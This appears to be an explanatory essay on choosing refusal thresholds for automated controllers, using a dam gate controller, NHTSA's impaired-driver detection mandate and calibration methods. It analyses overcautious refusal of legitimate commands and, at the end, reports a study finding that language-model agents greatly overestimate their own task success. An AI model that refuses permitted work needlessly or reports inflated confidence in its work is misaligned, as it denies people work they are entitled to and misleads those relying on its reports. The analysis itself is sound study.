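Experts can usually estimate parts of a cost better than the whole. A hydrologist can estimate how often a refusal would lead to a breach but has no special knowledge of how to value a death. Public authorities often base that value on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

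Suppose a breach would kill ten people on average and destroy $20 million of property. At $10 million per life, the total loss is $120 million. Early in the night, a wrongful refusal leads to a breach one time in 120, so C_R is $1 million. If a needless release kills 0.2 people on average and destroys $2 million of property, C_E is $4 million and t is again 0.2. Halving the value of a life lowers t to about 0.16, and doubling it raises t to about 0.23. The effect is modest because deaths contribute to both costs.

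A designer can also ask the people responsible for the dam how many wrongful refusals they would accept to prevent one wrongful compliance. If they are indifferent at n, then n · C_R = C_E, and

t = 1 / (1 + n)

People may find the question easier with actual counts. The engineers' 100 commands give these:

| Score p | Legitimate commands refused | Harmful commands stopped | Wrongful refusals per harmful command stopped |
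|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 57 | 3 | 19 |

Suppose the dam's safety board would refuse the first two groups, would execute the last, and cannot decide about the third. Then n is about 4, so t is 1/5 = 0.2. The board has to consider each row separately because the combined figures make refusing the third group look better than it is. Refusing the first three groups blocks 23 legitimate commands and stops 17 harmful ones, a ratio of only about 1.4, but the ratio in the third group alone is much higher.

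The designer can check the answer by asking the board at what probability of harm it would want a refusal. If the board says one in ten, n is 9, which differs from the first answer. The board may resolve the difference on reflection, or the designer can keep both values as a range. The question must also specify the water level and available backup. Near the crest, n should be 1/3, meaning the board would accept three needless releases to avoid one wrongful refusal.

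### Deciding with a range

Suppose we can only narrow the estimates for the early part of the night to 20 to 60 for C_R and 120 to 180 for C_E. The threshold could then be anywhere from 20/(20 + 180) = 0.1 to 60/(60 + 120) ≈ 0.33. Across this range, the controller should execute the commands scored 0.05 and refuse those scored 0.50 or 0.80. More precise estimates could change the decision only for the 20 of 100 commands scored 0.20.

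For a command at 0.20, the designer can compare what each choice could lose:

| Costs | Refuse | Execute | Extra cost of the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_R = 20, C_E = 180 | 16 | 36 | 20, from executing |
| C_R = 60, C_E = 120 | 48 | 24 | 24, from refusing |

Executing has a slightly smaller worst-case regret. If the designer can give average values for the two costs, these are enough for a risk-neutral decision, because the expected cost of each action is proportional to C_R or C_E. With averages of 40 and 150, t is 40/190, or about 0.21, and the controller executes. Averaging the two extreme thresholds would give about 0.22, but this method has no such justification. The extreme thresholds may also be impossible in practice. If both damage estimates come from the same flood map, an error in the map would probably push them in the same direction.

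### When refusal is the deadlier error

Some refusals result in deaths, so wrongful refusal can be as bad as wrongful compliance. Designers may assume that wrongful compliance is always worse because the machine then causes the harm directly. The benchmark *When Robots Say No* similarly weights safety violations more heavily than lost task progress. This ranking is reasonable when a refusal only delays a task.

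In another of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a passenger who needs to get to a hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, and the taxi refuses. They give no probabilities, so suppose that in a real emergency the longer route raises the passenger's chance of dying by 2 percentage points, while the turn has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone. C_R is then 0.02 − 0.0001 = 0.0199 expected deaths. If there is no emergency, the turn only adds the risk of a collision, so C_E is 0.0001. The threshold t is 0.0199/0.02 = 0.995, so the taxi should refuse only if it is more than 99.5% sure that the passenger is lying or mistaken. A designer might add to C_E for breaking the law and for encouraging other passengers to lie, but even if C_E were 100 times larger, t would be about 0.67.

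The refusal during the Warsaw landing was deadly, but wrongful compliance may still have been the worse error for that system, because reverse thrust in flight can bring down an aircraft.

### Lives and inconvenience

Many people object to measuring lives and inconvenience on the same scale. This objection has limited force for the dam because both errors can kill, and the threshold moved little when the value of a life doubled. It matters more for the warehouse robot, where refusing an order may waste ten minutes and obeying it may trap someone in a fire. If lives had absolute priority, the robot would refuse any order with p above zero, which is nearly every order.

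Any threshold between the extremes implies an exchange rate between lives and minutes, but that does not show that the rate is right or that the two have a common value. A regulator might choose a threshold because the people affected agreed to it, without believing that it measures what their lives are worth.

But inconsistent thresholds can cause avoidable errors even in the eyes of someone who rejects any common scale. Suppose two dams face the same stakes and each receives the engineers' 100 commands. The first refuses all of them, while the second refuses only those scored 0.50 or higher. If both instead refuse everything scored 0.20 or higher, the first dam executes 57 more legitimate commands and three more harmful ones. The second refuses 16 more legitimate commands and stops four more harmful ones. Together they make 41 fewer wrongful refusals and one fewer wrongful compliance. Someone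 can prefer that result without putting a price on a life, provided it is acceptable to shift some risk from one valley to the other.

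## Why most refusals can be wrong when harmful commands are rare

After a controller has run for a year, its owner will probably review the commands it refused and count the mistakes. The share of refusals that were wrong can be alarmingly high even if the controller rarely errs and its threshold is right, because that share, unlike the wrongful-refusal rate, depends heavily on the base rate of harmful commands.

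Write b for the base rate, r for the wrongful-refusal rate and m for the wrongful-compliance rate. Of all incoming commands, a fraction (1 − b) · r are legitimate commands that the controller refuses, and a fraction b · (1 − m) are harmful commands that it refuses. Bayes' rule divides the first fraction by the sum of the two:

**share of refusals that are wrong = (1 − b) · r / [(1 − b) · r + b · (1 − m)]**

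At the dam, refusing the two most suspicious groups of commands gave a wrongful-refusal rate of 8.75% and stopped 65% of harmful commands. If the controller goes on refusing the same evidence while harmful commands become rarer, 10,000 commands give these results:

| Base rate | Harmful commands refused | Legitimate commands refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,300 | 700 | 35% |
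| 1% | 65 | 866 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 874 | 99% |

The controller's two error rates are the same in every row. The share of refusals that are wrong rises only because fewer of the commands are harmful.

A controller that follows the threshold rule would adjust to a lower base rate, because the lower rate also lowers p. If its estimates are calibrated, it refuses only commands with p above t, so fewer than 1 − t of its refusals are wrong. Almost 80% of refusals can still be wrong at t = 0.2, and almost 99% at t = 0.01, the threshold for an order to close all the gates near the crest. Most refusals can therefore be wrong under the best possible policy whenever wrongful compliance is worse than wrongful refusal. If the share is above 1 − t, such as 93% at t = 0.2, the estimates or the threshold need correcting.

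### The car that would refuse a drunk driver

In 2021 the US Congress called for new passenger vehicles that can refuse impaired drivers. Harmful commands, in this case attempts to drive while impaired, are very rare in this setting. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act gave the Secretary of Transportation until 15 November 2024 to issue a safety standard requiring technology that detects an impaired driver and then prevents or limits the vehicle's operation. The technology could monitor how the person drives, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration is at or above 0.08 grams per decilitre (the legal limit in most states), or do both. It would have to work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube or taking any other step.

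The law allows up to three more years if the standard cannot yet meet the general requirements of US vehicle-safety law, and it requires annual reports on the delay. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), responsible for the standard, sent Congress such a report in February 2026. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), no vehicle in production can passively measure whether a driver has reached 0.08. Most driver-monitoring cameras look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. The agency considers current detectors' error rate near the legal limit "unacceptably high".

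NHTSA also lacks a finished test. By law, the test must be objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether a vehicle will pass. The agency has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath, but there are no production cars with alcohol sensors to try it on.

Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions. In WSLS's July 2026 local news report *Federal law could require impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles*, Miguel Perez of Virginia Tech said that sensing had improved but still could not detect impairment precisely enough.

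### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

NHTSA's report cites an estimate of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States, from a 2022 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. It also cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, the base rate is 127 million ÷ 227 billion, or about one trip in 1,790.

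For this calculation, a command to drive counts as harmful if the driver is impaired, although most such trips end without a crash. The chance of a crash goes into C_E, just as the chance of a breach went into C_R at the dam. Suppose that every car has a detector and that both error rates are 0.1%:

| | Sober driver | Impaired driver |
|---|---|---|
| Trips a year | 226,873 million | 127 million |
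| Car refuses | 227 million (wrongful refusals) | 126.9 million |
| Car drives | 226,646 million | 0.1 million (wrongful compliances) |

The car refuses about 354 million times, and 227 million of those refusals, or 64%, are wrong. The wrongful-refusal rate is still only 0.1%, so a sober driver who makes 1,000 trips a year could expect one refusal.

NHTSA gives a smaller number, writing that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. Multiplying 227 billion trips by 0.1% gives 227 million, more than twice the upper limit of "tens of millions". The agency does not show its calculation. It may have assumed that only some cars have detectors, as would be true for years after a rule covering new vehicles. If a tenth of trips were in equipped cars, there would be about 23 million errors. The share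 of refusals that are wrong would still be 64%, because the smaller fleet reduces correct and wrongful refusals by the same proportion.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here because it treats a sober person's missed trip as equal to letting a drunk person drive. Cars with no detector never refuse anyone, so their only errors are the 127 million impaired trips. That makes them accurate on 99.94% of trips, which is better than the 99.9% accurate detector, even though they stop no drunk drivers.

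### When the refusals are still worth it

NHTSA counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was at or above the limit, and estimates that alcohol helped cause 94% of such crashes. It puts the yearly cost of the deaths at about $165 billion, which matches 94% of 12,429 deaths at its value of $14.1 million each. Dividing that cost by 127 million impaired episodes gives about $1,300 per episode, a rough value for C_E. There is roughly one alcohol-caused death per 10,900 episodes.

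With both error rates at 0.1%, the detector prevents about $165 billion of harm and blocks 227 million sober trips. The harm prevented equals the cost of the blocked trips if each wrongful refusal costs about $730. The threshold formula gives the same answer, because 730 / (730 + 1,300) is about 0.36, the share of refusals that are right. If an average wrongful refusal costs less than $730, the average refusal does more good than harm, even though most refusals are wrong.

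Many blocked trips would surely cost much less than that. Someone who has to take a taxi to work might lose $50 in fares and time. So the 64% figure does not by itself condemn the detector. The result depends far more on the wrongful-refusal rate, as these figures show for a detector that still misses 0.1% of impaired drivers:

| Wrongful-refusal rate | Sober trips blocked a year | Share of refusals that are wrong | Break-even cost of a wrongful refusal |
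|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 billion | 95% | $73 |
| 0.1% | 227 million | 64% | $730 |
| 0.01% | 23 million | 15% | $7,300 |
| 0.001% | 2.3 million | 2% | $73,000 |

Catching more drunk drivers does little to lower the share of refusals that are wrong. A detector that caught all of them but still blocked 0.1% of sober trips would be wrong in 64% of its refusals, as before. To bring that share below half, it would have to block fewer than about one in 1,790 sober trips, which is roughly the base rate of drunk trips.

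The break-even cost should not be read as a target. In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2023), a notice seeking public evidence before proposing a rule, NHTSA asks what rate of false positives would burden unimpaired drivers too much. At $50 per wrongful refusal, the costs would balance if about 1.5% of sober trips were blocked. Someone who drives 1,000 times a year would then be wrongly refused about 15 times. Many owners would probably tape over the camera or otherwise defeat the detector, as workers do with machine guards, and the cost per refusal would no longer be $50.

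### Limits of the estimate

The figures come from different years, and the count of impaired episodes comes from the first year of the pandemic and may not match the number of trips made at or above the legal limit. If there were twice as many episodes, 254 million a year, the share of refusals that are wrong would fall from 64% to 47%. But the break-even cost would stay at about $730. It equals the harm prevented divided by the number of sober trips blocked, and doubling the episodes changes neither, because the same deaths would be spread over more episodes.

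Newer data on deaths change the result only slightly. EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026) gives NHTSA's count for 2024 as 11,904, which would lower the break-even cost to about $695. The $165 billion excludes injuries and property damage, so including them would raise the break-even cost.

But a detector would not prevent all the harm. In its 2023 notice, NHTSA asks whether a drunk person whose car won't start might walk home in the road, or get a sober person to start the car and then take the wheel. In a press release, Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026), which campaigned for the law, cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. The break-even cost is about $620 if 10,000 lives are saved, and about $360 if the detector prevents only half the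 deaths that alcohol causes. Neither figure includes the price of the equipment.

**Refusals can be worthwhile on average even when those near the limit are not.** The dam's safety board faced the same problem with its combined figures. Suppose that 120 million of the 354 million refusals follow very high readings, and 114 million of those are correct. The other 234 million follow readings close to the limit, and only 13 million of those are correct. If a wrongful refusal costs $200, all the refusals together have a net benefit of about $120 billion. Refusing only after very high readings raises that to about $147 billion, because the refusals near the limit cost more than they save. They would break even only if a wrongful refusal cost about $76, and probably less, since a driver just over the limit is likely to be less dangerous than the average impaired driver.

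**Some blocked trips are emergencies.** Suppose one blocked sober trip in 1,000 is an emergency drive to hospital, and the delay raises the patient's chance of dying by 2 percentage points. If each death is valued at $14.1 million, these emergencies add $282 to the average cost of a wrongful refusal, over a third of the $730. NHTSA's 2023 notice also describes an alcohol-impaired camper who needs the car to escape a wildfire. That command is legitimate if staying is more dangerous than driving. The calculation counts refusing it as correct, so it understates the number of wrongful refusals.

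**The errors may fall repeatedly on the same people.** The notice asks how driver monitoring could allow for facial and bodily differences and chronic health conditions. Suppose cars wrongly refused 0.1% of all sober trips. If all those refusals fell on drivers who make 1% of sober trips, their cars would refuse one sober trip in ten. A person could cope with one refused trip a year, but would struggle to keep a job with a car that refused that often.

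### Making fewer refusals wrong

One way to lower the share of wrong refusals is to use detectors only where harmful commands are more common. US courts and states already require many people convicted of drunk driving to fit ignition interlocks, which keep the engine off until the driver passes a breath test. If one in 20 starts by this group were an attempt to drive drunk, a device with both error rates at 0.1% would be wrong in only about 2% of its refusals. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) shows that the devices block many starts, but a count of blocked starts gives neither the base rate nor the share of wrong refusals, and it could include sober drivers stopped by mistake.

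For ordinary drivers, NHTSA has considered starting with a blood alcohol limit of 0.15, almost twice the legal limit of 0.08, and lowering it to 0.08 as sensors improve. At 0.15, the detector would mistakenly give fewer sober drivers a reading over the limit, and it would still stop the most heavily impaired. Because the law refers to the 0.08 limit, the agency treats the 0.15 limit as a first phase only.

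NHTSA has also considered using two kinds of evidence. A sensor would detect small traces of alcohol, which might come from hand sanitiser, and the car would then check the driver's eyes and steering for signs of impairment. Suppose the first test flags 1% of sober drivers and 99% of impaired ones. About one flagged driver in 19 is then impaired, compared with one in 1,790 before the test. If the second test flags 1% of the sober drivers flagged by the first and 90% of the impaired ones, the car wrongly refuses about 23 million trips and correctly refuses 113 million. Only 17% of refusals are wrong, although each test alone wrongly flags sober drivers ten times as often as the 99.9% accurate detector does.

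This result holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. A tired sober driver with sanitiser on her hands could fail both. Together, the tests also miss about 11% of impaired drivers, and a steering test can't begin until the car is moving.

### Before the car moves and after

NHTSA considers it likely that preventing a car from moving would be effective if the car detects alcohol before the trip starts. A wrongful refusal then usually leaves a sober person at home or in a car park. In traffic, the same error could leave that person stopped in a lane with other vehicles approaching. In its December 2024 report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, NHTSA warned that another vehicle might hit a car that stops in its lane, or that the stop might strand an impaired driver in an unfamiliar area.

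Stopping in traffic changes both costs. Suppose one such stop in 10,000 kills someone. At $14.1 million per death, each stop costs $1,410 on average, more than the $1,300 cost of an average impaired trip. C_E is then negative, so stopping the car would do more harm than good even if the detector were certain the driver was drunk. The exception would be a driver much more dangerous than the average impaired driver, such as one weaving across lanes.

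Automatic emergency brakes have made this kind of mistake in traffic. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking-news article from November 2026, describes an investigation into the brakes on certain Freightliner trucks. NHTSA had 18 complaints that the brakes came on with no obstacle in the road, and some of the trucks stopped completely in the travel lane.

### The dispute over the rule

Rana Abbas Taylor lost her sister, brother-in-law, nephew and two nieces in 2019, when a driver with almost four times the legal limit hit their car in Kentucky. She says in *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*, an Associated Press report in The Independent, that when manufacturers ask for more time, she hears that "more people need to die". Her argument has force because a car with no detector starts for every drunk driver, a wrongful-compliance rate of 100%, so waiting also does harm. A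 detector set at 0.15 should have stopped a driver that far over the limit.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, told regulators in 2024 that impairment detectors needed much more research before a mandate. It argued that a false positive on even one trip in 10,000 could stop thousands of unimpaired drivers a day. With a detector in every car, the figure would be about 62,000. But if the detector caught nearly all impaired drivers, only 15% of refusals would be wrong at that rate, and the gains would outweigh the losses unless each wrongful refusal cost more than $7,300. The carmakers' example is therefore a better argument for such a detector than against it. Their stronger point is that nobody has shown that such a detector can be built. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim close to 99.9% accuracy. Brooks (2026), testifying to Congress for the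 Center for Auto Safety, nevertheless accused the industry of continuing to resist rules on impairment detection.

Some opponents in Congress object to the refusal itself. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky described a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then classifies her as impaired and disables itself. This objection applies more to systems that judge people by their driving and stop them on the road than to an alcohol test before the trip. Burke reports in *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech* that Massie also asked how a driver could appeal. That question applies to both designs, especially if the same people face repeated refusals.

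Representative Scott Perry of Pennsylvania objected to punishing everybody for a crime that only some commit. Testing all drivers instead of only convicted ones greatly increases the share of refusals that are wrong. An average benefit of billions of dollars does not settle whether the burden on sober people is fair. But sober people, including the Abbas family's relatives, also gain from having fewer drunk drivers on the road. Critics have also called the detector a government "kill switch". MADD replies that the law authorises neither remote shutdown nor tracking.

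In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against Massie's attempt to block funding for the rule. In June its Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to adopt a similar amendment, according to Breitbart News' *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*. The committee then voted 34 to 27 to approve the spending bill containing it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). The funding ban would take effect only if Congress enacted it.

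NHTSA had not issued or formally proposed the rule by 24 October 2026, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column critical of the mandate. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), published on 19 November, does not list the rule among the agency's late-2026 initiatives either. There was no sign of a proposal by early December. The three-year extension that the law allows would end in November 2027. Carmakers would probably need two or three years after a final rule to install the technology.

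## How confidence in the estimate should affect the decision

People use "confidence" to mean three things. Suppose the gate controller gives a command a 0.15 probability of harm. Confidence can mean that number, which makes the command 85% likely to be legitimate. It can mean calibration, which is whether about 15 in every 100 commands with this score turn out to be harmful. Or it can mean the amount of evidence behind the number. The 0.15 might come from 20 similar commands, three of them harmful, or from 1,000, 150 of them harmful. If the next five such commands all prove harmful, the harmful share rises to 8/25, or 0.32, in the smaller set but only to 155/1,005, or about 0.154, in the larger one.

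If the controller must act at once, its estimates are calibrated and the costs are fixed, its decision should depend only on p, not on how much evidence produced the estimate. Early in the night, C_R is 40 and C_E is 160, so t is 0.2. At p = 0.15, executing costs 24 on average and refusing costs 34. If a designer lowered the threshold to 0.1 because the evidence seemed thin, the controller would refuse, at an extra cost of 10 per command on average. Lowering t for this reason counts the doubt about the command twice, because p already includes it.

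New evidence changes p. A call from a farmer upstream who can see the flood might lower it to 0.03, and a report of stolen credentials might raise it to 0.6, but the threshold stays at 0.2 until the costs change. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) separates the estimate from the threshold in a robot controller that gets its probabilities from a language model, so new costs don't require a new estimate.

Weak evidence leaves a calibrated estimate close to the base rate, so missing evidence is not in itself a reason to refuse. If the dam's instruments fail and the controller's only information is that a command has arrived, it should execute the command when 1% of commands are harmful and refuse it when a wave of forgeries raises that share to 30%.

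### The cost of a miscalibrated estimate

Suppose the controller reports a 0.10 probability of harm for a group of commands, but 30% of them are harmful. Because 0.10 is below the threshold of 0.2, it executes them at an average cost of 0.30 × 160 = 48, when refusing would cost 0.70 × 40 = 28. If it instead reports 0.30 and only 10% are harmful, it refuses at an average cost of 36, when executing would cost 16. In this example, both errors add 20 to the average cost per command.

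The loss follows from the two average costs. Write f for the true frequency of harm. The cost of executing minus the cost of refusing is

f · C_E − (1 − f) · C_R = (f − t) · (C_R + C_E)

so whenever the reported probability and f fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the controller loses |f − t| · (C_R + C_E). In the example that is 0.1 × 200 = 20.

An error in the estimated probability of harm doesn't change the decision when the estimate and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold, t. If t is below 0.50, a controller that reports 0.50 for commands that are harmful 90% of the time will still refuse them. Near the crest, where t is 0.75, reporting 0.10 instead of 0.30 makes no difference because the controller should execute the command in both cases. A controller with several thresholds therefore needs accurate estimates around each of them, but can tolerate large errors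 elsewhere.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows such errors. To make one, an engineer groups past commands by the probability of harm the controller reported, then plots that probability on the horizontal axis and the share that proved harmful on the vertical axis. Calibrated estimates lie on the diagonal. The group in the example would appear at (0.10, 0.30), well above the diagonal, which means the controller underestimates the probability of harm.

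The diagram needs enough cases in each group. If the controller's estimate of 0.10 were correct, a group of 20 would contain six or more harmful commands only about 1% of the time, so finding six would be good evidence of a fault. A group of five would contain two or more about 8% of the time, so finding two would be weak evidence of a fault.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines two common measures that each reduce the diagram to a single number, where lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the reported probability and the observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counting harmful as 1 and legitimate as 0. A report of 0.10 scores 0.81 if the command is harmful and 0.01 if it is legitimate.

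The table uses the engineers' 100 commands to show how the two differ. It compares the original scores, the same scores after the software fault halves them, and the scores from a controller that ignores all evidence and always reports the base rate of 0.20.

| Reported probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Total cost below the crest (t = 0.2) | Total cost near the crest (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
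| Original scores | 0 | 0.10 | 1,400 | 2,880 |
| Halved scores | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| 0.20 for every command | 0 | 0.16 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

The controller that ignores the evidence has a perfect ECE. Lin and colleagues likewise note that any constant forecast equal to the base rate is calibrated but does not distinguish one case from another. The Brier score penalises such a forecast because it also rewards estimates that separate harmful commands from legitimate ones. The halved scores have the worst ECE, yet below the crest they cost no more than the originals, since halving moves no group to the costlier side of 0.2. Near the crest, halving costs 320 because the controller no longer refuses the most suspicious group.

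ECE also depends on how the engineer groups the scores, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method looks best. Suppose one group covers scores from 0.1 to 0.3. Half its commands scored 0.15, and 25% of those were harmful. The other half scored 0.25, and 15% of those were harmful. The average score and the overall frequency of harm are both 0.20, so the measured error is zero, but a controller with a threshold between 0.15 and 0.25 makes the wrong choice for both halves. An engineer who cares about one threshold should put a group boundary there and measure the error on each side separately.

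### Repairing the estimate

The usual repairs leave the controller's scores in the same order and change only their size. They work on the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a number T, which the engineer chooses to fit cases with known outcomes. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, multiplies the log odds by one fitted number and adds another:

new log odds = a · (old log odds) + b

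*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, treats temperature scaling as the special case in which b is zero. With two possible labels, temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and moves all other scores either closer to 0.5 or further from it. It therefore cannot correct a controller that underestimates harm everywhere, but adding b can.

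In the example, dividing the log odds by a temperature of about 2.6 changes the mistaken 0.10 to 0.30. Adding 1.35 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 3.9, has the same effect. But the first correction changes a score of 0.90 to 0.70, while the second changes it to 0.97. The engineer can't tell which correction is right from the commands scored 0.10 alone, and so needs outcomes for high scores too.

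An engineer could instead leave the scores alone and move the threshold. If the true odds of harm are about 3.9 times those implied by the controller's score, refusing above a raw score of 0.06 has the same effect as correcting the score and refusing above 0.2. Near the crest, the equivalent raw threshold is 0.44. Correcting the scores is simpler because the engineer makes one change instead of recalculating every threshold the controller uses.

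### When conditions change

Corrections tend to work on new cases of the same kind. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that corrections fitted to one part of a dataset also worked on the part held back for testing. They are much less reliable when the cases come from a different source.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperature scaling on one collection of chest X-rays and applied it to another. Expected calibration error improved slightly at best, while confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of model and disease. The fitted temperatures were below 1, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. That improves average calibration when most predictions are right, but it also raises confidence in the wrong ones. Derner cites earlier work in which corrections fitted in one domain and applied in another made calibration worse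 in about a third of cases.

The same thing could happen at the dam. Suppose the engineers correct every raw score of 0.10 to 0.30 because forgeries are common. The owner then replaces the credentials system and forgeries become rarer, so commands with a raw score of 0.10 really are harmful 10% of the time. The old correction still raises the score to 0.30, so the controller refuses each of these commands at an expected cost of 36, when executing it would have an expected cost of 16. Without the correction, the controller would have correctly executed them.

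In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a calibration correction learned on one dataset sometimes worked better on a second dataset than a correction learned there. This happened when the second dataset's bias was too weak to learn from but ran in the same direction as the first's. A designer rarely knows the direction in advance, and finding out takes cases with known outcomes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of recalibration for language models that judge answers, includes methods that refit the correction with only 16 labelled cases from the new setting, but a dam might not receive 16 emergency commands in decades.

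Another approach is to detect when a case is unlike the data used for calibration. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for chat models that refuse too much or too little. Its system calculates a refusal score from the model's internal state and calibrates it by Platt scaling. If a separate test finds that the request doesn't resemble the calibration data, the system keeps the chat model's first response. That is a sensible fallback for a chatbot that already refuses many harmful requests. A gate controller has no first response to keep, so its designer must decide how it handles unfamiliar commands, and that decision still depends on the costs of wrongful refusal and wrongful compliance.

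### What spread adds

Suppose the dam receives commands over two radio links, and a technician reports that someone has tampered with one of them but does not know which. A command to open the spillway arrives over the first link. If that link is sound, p is 0.05, and if not, p is 0.25. The two cases are equally likely, so the mean of p is 0.15. If the controller must decide now, it should execute the command, because the average cost is 24 for executing and 34 for refusing.

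Now suppose that a camera on the relay cabinet can show at once, and at no cost, whether the seal is broken.

| What the camera shows | p | Better action | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal intact | 0.05 | Execute | 8 |
| Seal broken | 0.25 | Refuse | 30 |

Each result is equally likely, so the average cost with the check is (8 + 30)/2 = 19. Compared with executing straight away, the check lowers the average cost by 5, while refusing because the estimate is uncertain would raise it by 10.

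The check is valuable only because it can change the decision. If the two possible values were 0.12 and 0.18, the mean would still be 0.15, but the controller would execute whatever the camera showed, so the check would save nothing. With possible values of 0 and 0.30, the check would save 10. The saving also grows when one unknown affects many decisions. If ten such commands are due over the first link, checking the seal once saves 50. Without the check, executing all ten costs an average of 80 if the link is sound and 400 if it is not, so an owner who fears large losses has a further reason to check.

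Inspecting the seal cannot settle whether a particular command is harmful, because even on the tampered link three-quarters of the commands are legitimate. Lin and colleagues describe the usual distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is the noise that remains. They add that the distinction is less clear for a system that can act, because it can sometimes remove noise by repeating a query. A gate controller could similarly read a faulty gauge twice.

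Some theorists have questioned whether a "probability of a probability" means anything. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) argues that the probability used for a decision must equal the average of the possible ones, as 0.15 does here. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) argues that the second layer adds nothing, because the model that produces the estimate already contains the information about its accuracy. At the dam, the controller can treat "someone has tampered with this link" like any other uncertain event, with a probability of one half. The argument is sound when the model's information is available, but a controller that passes on only the number 0.15 leaves out that information, so the operator cannot tell whether checking the seal would be worthwhile.

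### Planning for the worst plausible probability

The calculation assumed that each link was equally likely to be the tampered one. Someone may object that nobody knows this, and that a forger who has tampered with a link will choose to use it. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) questions why we should be certain of each possibility's probability when we are uncertain about the possibilities themselves, and points out that a small error in these probabilities can change a decision just as an error in p can. If the chance that the first link is the tampered one were above 75% rather than 50%, the mean would exceed 0.2 and the controller should refuse.

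A designer who will not assign these probabilities has only a range for each action. With p somewhere between 0.05 and 0.25, refusing costs between 30 and 38 on average and executing costs between 8 and 40. The ranges overlap, so they do not settle the choice. An ambiguity-averse designer, one who dislikes relying on unknown probabilities, may compare the worst figures. Executing is worst when p is high and refusing is worst when p is low:

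worst cost of executing = (highest plausible p) · C_E

worst cost of refusing = (1 − lowest plausible p) · C_R

Below the crest these are 40 and 38, so the designer refuses, although the average favours executing. With the same range of p near the crest, where C_R is 480, the worst cost of refusing is 456 and the designer executes. Worst-case planning can even favour executing when the average favours refusal. Suppose that near the crest p is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.95:

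| Situation | Average cost: refuse / execute | Choice by average | Worst cost: refuse / execute | Choice by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the crest, p is 0.05 or 0.25 | 34 / 24 | Execute | 38 / 40 | Refuse |
| Near the crest, p is 0.65 or 0.95 | 96 / 128 | Refuse | 168 / 152 | Execute |

In the second row, the worst case is that the controller refuses a command that is fairly likely to be legitimate when the dam is about to overtop. A designer who used only the highest plausible p, here 0.95, would miss this. Using the highest p always makes refusal look better because it counts only the danger of executing.

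With the worst-case rule, the designer does not have to defend the figure of one half. Refusing below the crest keeps the average cost at 38 or less, whichever link was tampered with. If one half was right, however, refusing adds 10 per command. The result also depends on the ends of the range, which are often the least certain numbers in the analysis. Lowering the top of the range from 0.25 to 0.23 would reduce the worst cost of executing to about 37 and reverse the choice.

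The rule is also odd in that it scores executing as if the link were tampered with and refusing as if it were sound, when only one can be true. This is easier to justify against a forger who can react to the controller's policy than against a storm. For a controller that mostly faces honest mistakes and bad weather, the average cost is usually the better guide, with any special fear of a breach included in C_R. Using the camera is better under both approaches, because looking at the seal lowers the average cost from 24 to 19 and the worst cost from 38 to 30.

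### How well language-model agents estimate their own success

Most recent evidence on the calibration of language-model agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools) concerns whether they can predict their own success, not whether they can judge if a command is harmful. But a designer who lets such an agent supply p, the probability of harm, would depend on the same ability to state probabilities.

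In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software-repair tasks, then had each model review the finished repairs and estimate the chance that they worked.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

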